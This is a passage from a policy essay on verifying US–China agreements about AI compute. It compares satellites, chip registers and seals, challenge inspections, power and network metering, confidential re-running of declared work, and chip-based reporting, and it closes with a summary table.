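*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying more on tracking chips than on finding secret data centres, partly because many small sites may be able to train a model together. It suggests that even clusters of around 5,000 chips might need monitoring for this reason. Tracking works best for new chips, which monitors can follow from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if this tracking succeeds, monitors need to search only for chips that were already hidden when the treaty began. That hidden stock could not grow,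 and some of it would fail each year, though better algorithms could make the remaining chips more useful.

Governments can reduce the problem by starting to watch before they have an agreement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and deploy their own ways of monitoring AI compute that don't rely on other countries' cooperation. Satellites can already photograph a building site while the roof is open and the cooling equipment is on the ground, whereas inspectors can't enter until a treaty admits them.

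## What inspectors and agreed access add

A government can agree to several measures short of admitting inspectors. The mildest is to make its data centres easier to watch from outside. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues repeats two promises from the 1972 ABM Treaty, not to interfere with national technical means (NTM) and not to conceal things from them. A state that built a false roof over a row of cooling towers could then be in breach as soon as someone noticed the roof, whatever was underneath.

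### Lists, notices and fewer sites

Declarations would help satellite analysts more. The draft's register would list each cluster's location, chip types, serial numbers and network connections, with updates every 90 days. An analyst who spotted an unlisted data centre would not have to prove its purpose, because a large cluster missing from the register would itself be a violation. Similarly, the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation because of where it stood.

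The parties also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and inspectors may watch the move. For an earlier, milder stage, Scher and colleagues imagine the United States and China exchanging confidential lists of data centres once a year and announcing large training runs in advance. Notice of new construction would also fit this stage, so that satellite analysts would know where to look before the roof went on.

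Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data fairly readily, because it is less sensitive than most intelligence. Monitors would get readings they might otherwise have to steal, but a dishonest state could edit the records, and the records would leave out sites with their own generators. Monitors would also still have to tell data centres apart from look-alikes such as aluminium smelters. Under the draft, inspectors would visit every smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data centre.

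The draft's most far-reaching measure is to gather the chips into a limited number of declared sites, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport. Large data centres stay where they are, while smaller clusters move into bigger buildings and their owners use them remotely. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if other checks fail, someone can cut the power to all the chips in such a site from one place. Scher and colleagues add that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a party breaks the agreement. A government that already fears sabotage is unlikely to see that as an advantage.

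The timetable looks optimistic. The treaty text allows 120 days to register every cluster, but according to an appendix, clusters of 16 chips are not expected to be registered until the second year.

### Counting the chips

A state could falsify any of these declarations, so inspectors would have to check them. A first inspection of a declared data centre might go like this:

1. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register and check that each one is in its rack, with the right serial number.
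2. They compare the building with its plans and look for rooms that the plans leave out. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants, starting during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centres.
3. They install cameras and tamper-evident seals, so that nobody can remove, add or rewire chips unnoticed between visits.
4. They set up checks at the gates on equipment going in or out.

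Inspectors may need to check only a small sample. Suppose a country declares a million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, to a hidden facility. If inspectors check 300 chips chosen at random from the declared total, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. This assumes that the owner can't bring the chips back or relabel others before the inspectors arrive, which is why the cameras matter. Sampling would not detect smuggled chips that the state never declared.

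Nearly all the methods for inspection and agreed access already exist. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates that chip counts could be ready in under a year and joint monitoring of the gates in under two years. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, inspections could be deployed now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors would learn the site's layout and the number and type of its chips, but would not need to see any model or code.

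A state unwilling to accept even this could agree to less intrusive checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which an auditor directs the camera, and requests to return particular chips at short notice. It classes the return requests as novel and suggests using export controls to test methods for a later treaty. Returning a chip shows that the owner still controls it, but doesn't show where it was beforehand.

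Inspectors would add even more at chip factories. By counting wafers and rejects, they could expose a secret diversion of chips that outsiders would mistake for a low yield. The draft would stop production wherever monitors can't track the chips. It would also count finished chips that break as working until monitors certify their destruction. But yields are valuable commercial secrets, so a chipmaker might resist inspectors more than a data centre owner would.

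### From a satellite image to a visit

Routine visits don't reach a site that the state has left off the register. For those the draft provides challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a place that another party suspects. Suppose American analysts notice a plain building in Inner Mongolia with a row of cooling towers and warm transformers. They estimate that it draws 12 MW, and it isn't on China's register. Under the draft, the case could develop as follows:

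1. Washington raises its concern. Beijing has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, and says that the building is a cryptocurrency mine.
2. The analysts can't disprove this from outside, so Washington asks for an inspection.
3. The request goes to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. If the council approves, Beijing must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime foreign officials may watch the site and search vehicles and people leaving it.
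4. The inspectors go in and look at the machines.

An inspector a metre away can easily tell cryptocurrency mining machines from AI servers, so a visit settles which of the two a site holds, when more satellite images might never have done so. It would also clear an innocent owner, which outside monitoring rarely does.

A guilty owner would struggle to empty the building in a day. At eight chips to a server, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers, and even if those were removed, the cooling and power equipment would still be there. Erasing the data is much quicker. The inspectors could therefore prove that China had hidden a cluster, but perhaps not what anyone had trained on it. The example agreement's first rule requires only proof of the hidden cluster.

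The process could be too slow for short runs. If Beijing uses all the time it is allowed, the process takes at least six days, plus the council's deliberations. That is fast enough to interrupt a month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, but not a three-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s.

The council is a more serious weakness, because it decides by consensus. Either China or the United States could veto a visit to its own territory. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, which gives each member the right to request one anywhere on another's territory, but that right is worth much less if the accused country can refuse. The other side could still learn something from a veto. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could respond to an unresolved suspicion by asking for a narrow but more intrusive check, demanding that the owner pause the cluster, or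 imposing partial penalties.

The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. The hypothetical search described earlier left 25 innocent buildings on the list, with a 73 per cent chance that the hidden data centre was on it too. Inspecting 20 buildings chosen at random from the list would find the data centre with a probability of 0.73 × 20/26, or 56 per cent. Without inspections, the analysts would have no proof that any of the buildings was the hidden data centre.

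### Checking what the chips did

Chip counts do little to verify compliance with the agreement's second rule, which bans undeclared training runs. Outside monitoring is also weakest here, and the checks that could help all require access to the chips, their cables or the code.

A power meter under the monitor's control reveals the least, but operators can disguise training, as the tests from 2026 showed. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests making the meter harder to fool by letting an inspector read the code once while recording the chips' power use. After that, the inspector only has to check that the pattern hasn't changed, so the operator exposes its code briefly rather than permanently. The equipment is simple, but there is no public evidence that the method would work against a state that tried to imitate the approved pattern.

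Another approach restricts the chips instead of watching them. Engineers would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The chips could still answer text queries but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors and cameras would monitor the cables without access to any code. The method needs only minor changes to existing equipment, but it would hinder permitted work with images and video. Training methods designed for slow connections also make it less reliable.

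The most ambitious check is to repeat some of the work that an operator has declared. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a version that works roughly like this:

1. A device on the network cables turns the traffic into cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them.
2. Later, the operator sends the real data and code to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and guard.
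3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments and test whether the work followed the rules, for instance by re-running a sample of it.
4. The monitor receives only the result.

If everything works, the monitor learns whether the declared job was genuine and permitted, and almost nothing else. An article in Lawfare presents this kind of computation as much better than having people examine sensitive material. But if the neutral centre leaks, a rival gets the model. *Mechanisms to Verify* also calls infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

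The equipment is at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would capture the traffic. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot re-running system on a single rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted racks of H100 servers with instruments for a government-funded team to attack, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes.

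Re-running also has to cover enough of the work. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month. If the treaty's limit is 10²⁴, the operator would have to account for about 99 per cent of the chips' time, because 1 per cent of a month's operations would be enough for an illegal run. At a limit of 10²⁶, the operator could leave 5 per cent unexplained for well over a year before the gap was large enough for an illegal run. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, and a cheater could try to hide other work in the time allowed for these repeats.

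Chips could also supply monitors with records of their own activity. Many already have security features that restrict them to approved system software and let them sign records of what they have done. In principle, these records would give monitors the clearest view of a chip's work while exposing little sensitive information. But Baker and colleagues think a capable state could probably hack the current security features, and Scher and colleagues expect properly secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

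Until these methods mature, inspectors could read the code that the chips are running, which is possible today but exposes the most information. The draft's last resort is to switch the chips off whenever monitors can't get enough assurance, and have inspectors confirm that they stay off.

These checks cover only the chips a monitor knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so rules on permitted use would inspire confidence only if monitors covered nearly every cluster. Even a very intrusive treaty therefore needs someone to search for hidden facilities.

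### How much four proposals ask of outside monitoring

*Mechanisms to Verify* relies least on that search, treating it as an addition to chip tracking. It says the search might work if the treaty covered only sites with more than about 50,000 chips, but it would not make a treaty depend on the search.

Harack and colleagues consider outside monitoring essential but limited. Satellites and spies would show the broad shape of a rival's computing and power infrastructure, which makes it risky for the rival to leave a site out of its declaration. They would reveal little about what the chips compute.

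Baker and colleagues treat NTM separately from espionage. Besides intelligence work, their six layers of verification include whistleblowers, interviews, features in the chips, network taps and sensors such as power meters. Each layer could in principle check every kind of rule. Satellite images are only a supplement, because a cheater could get around them. Inspections for undeclared clusters are also a supplement, because inspectors need to be told where to look. Evading a supplement can still expose a cheater to another layer. For example, a state that builds a data centre under the sea to avoid satellites has to hire one of the few companies able to build it, whose staff may reveal it.

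The draft treaty relies on NTM the most. It protects them legally, has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, and lets their findings trigger challenge inspections. For checking another country, its appendix rates satellites and electricity monitoring as very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. At 1,000, it rates satellites as only somewhat useful and electricity monitoring as of no use, while inspections remain very useful down to 100. Inspectors can recognise a small cluster easily enough, but only after someone has found the building that houses it.

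Koopmanschap and Barten compared these proposals with four others and found that they pay more attention to controlling known chips than to finding hidden ones. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less compute. The emphasis seems misplaced, because a cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected. Baker and colleagues likewise say that verification in general is about as strong as its weakest part.

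### Could the checks be ready in a few years?

Harack and colleagues claim that rules on AI work in data centres could become verifiable "within a few years if serious efforts are made". They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that training spread over many small sites works almost as well as training in one place and that treaties will cover even secret military uses. They think the devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work. Their summary table is a little more cautious, listing such rules as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, also says a system able to work at scale may take a few years of intense effort.

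Much of the case against this timetable comes from people who want verification to succeed. Harack and colleagues say that the cost, difficulty and time needed to install network devices at scale are still open questions. *Mechanisms to Verify* expects most methods to need years of research before anyone can use them. Baker and colleagues think states could get round the technical layers until that research makes substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's creators say that level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

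Serious work has also been slow to start. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one promising family of devices, about the price of 130 H100s, and a further $2–10 million announced in 2025 for a wider group. A system on one rack in 2026 is real progress, but the treaty would need something that works on tens of thousands of chips against a hostile government. A few years seems realistic for counting chips and limiting their connections, but optimistic for confidentially re-running a rival's most valuable work.

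China's reaction to chip tracking is a further obstacle. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed putting location tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The proposed tracking would have served American export controls and given China nothing in return, so the episode is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a mutual register. But suspicion of back doors is hard to dispel because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Simple devices outside the chip, which both sides can examine or build together, may be easier to agree on.

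Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, think that people working on AI verification often confuse two models. In the first, the IAEA checks that a country isn't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In the second, arms control, rivals check that each other's weapons stay within agreed limits, and they negotiate new rules each time. The example agreement resembles the second model, although most of the sites would belong to private companies, as in the first.

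Panda and McKeon also advise against planning for the worst case, since uncertainty about a rival's abilities can push governments into harmful choices. This advice is useful for AI because someone can always imagine a smaller hidden cluster. Negotiators who insisted on ruling out every one would probably argue for years, as test-ban negotiators did over whether to allow three inspections or seven. Panda and McKeon recommend defining terms carefully, recruiting technical advisers early, and holding an exchange between verification experts. The Joint Verification Experiments are a precedent for such an exchange. The first brought Soviet specialists to the American nuclear test site in Nevada.

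The methods compare as follows, from those that need no consent to those that need the most:

| Method | Consent needed | What it observes | What it misses | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None, though a promise not to conceal helps | Large buildings, cooling, heat, construction | Small or disguised sites, and what chips compute | Little that rivals can't already see |
| Covert collection | None, and the target resists | Plans, files, test results, hidden projects | Well-guarded projects; sources may lie | Potentially everything, including models |
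| Declarations and notices | Agreement to report | The sites, chips and runs that a state admits to | Whatever the state leaves out | Locations and total compute |
| Shared electricity data | Access to utility records | Large, steady loads | Sites with their own generators, look-alikes, small clusters | When and how heavily sites operate |
| Chip counts, cameras and seals | Regular entry to declared sites | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Undeclared chips, and what chips compute | Layout, hardware and weak points |
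| Chip factory inspections | Entry to factories | Output, yields and diversion | Chips made before the treaty | Yields and manufacturing methods |
| Challenge inspections | Entry at short notice, and approval of each visit | Whether a suspected site holds AI chips | Sites that nobody suspects, and erased work | Anything else on the site |
| Power and network meters | Devices inside the data centre | Signs of training | Well-disguised training | The timing and scale of the work |
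| Chip-based reporting | Secure chips that both sides trust | The work that each chip records | Work on hacked or undeclared chips | Little if secure, a great deal if not |
| Re-running declared work | Models, data and code sent to a neutral centre | Whether declared jobs were genuine and permitted | Work on undeclared chips | Almost nothing if the centre is secure, the models if it leaks |
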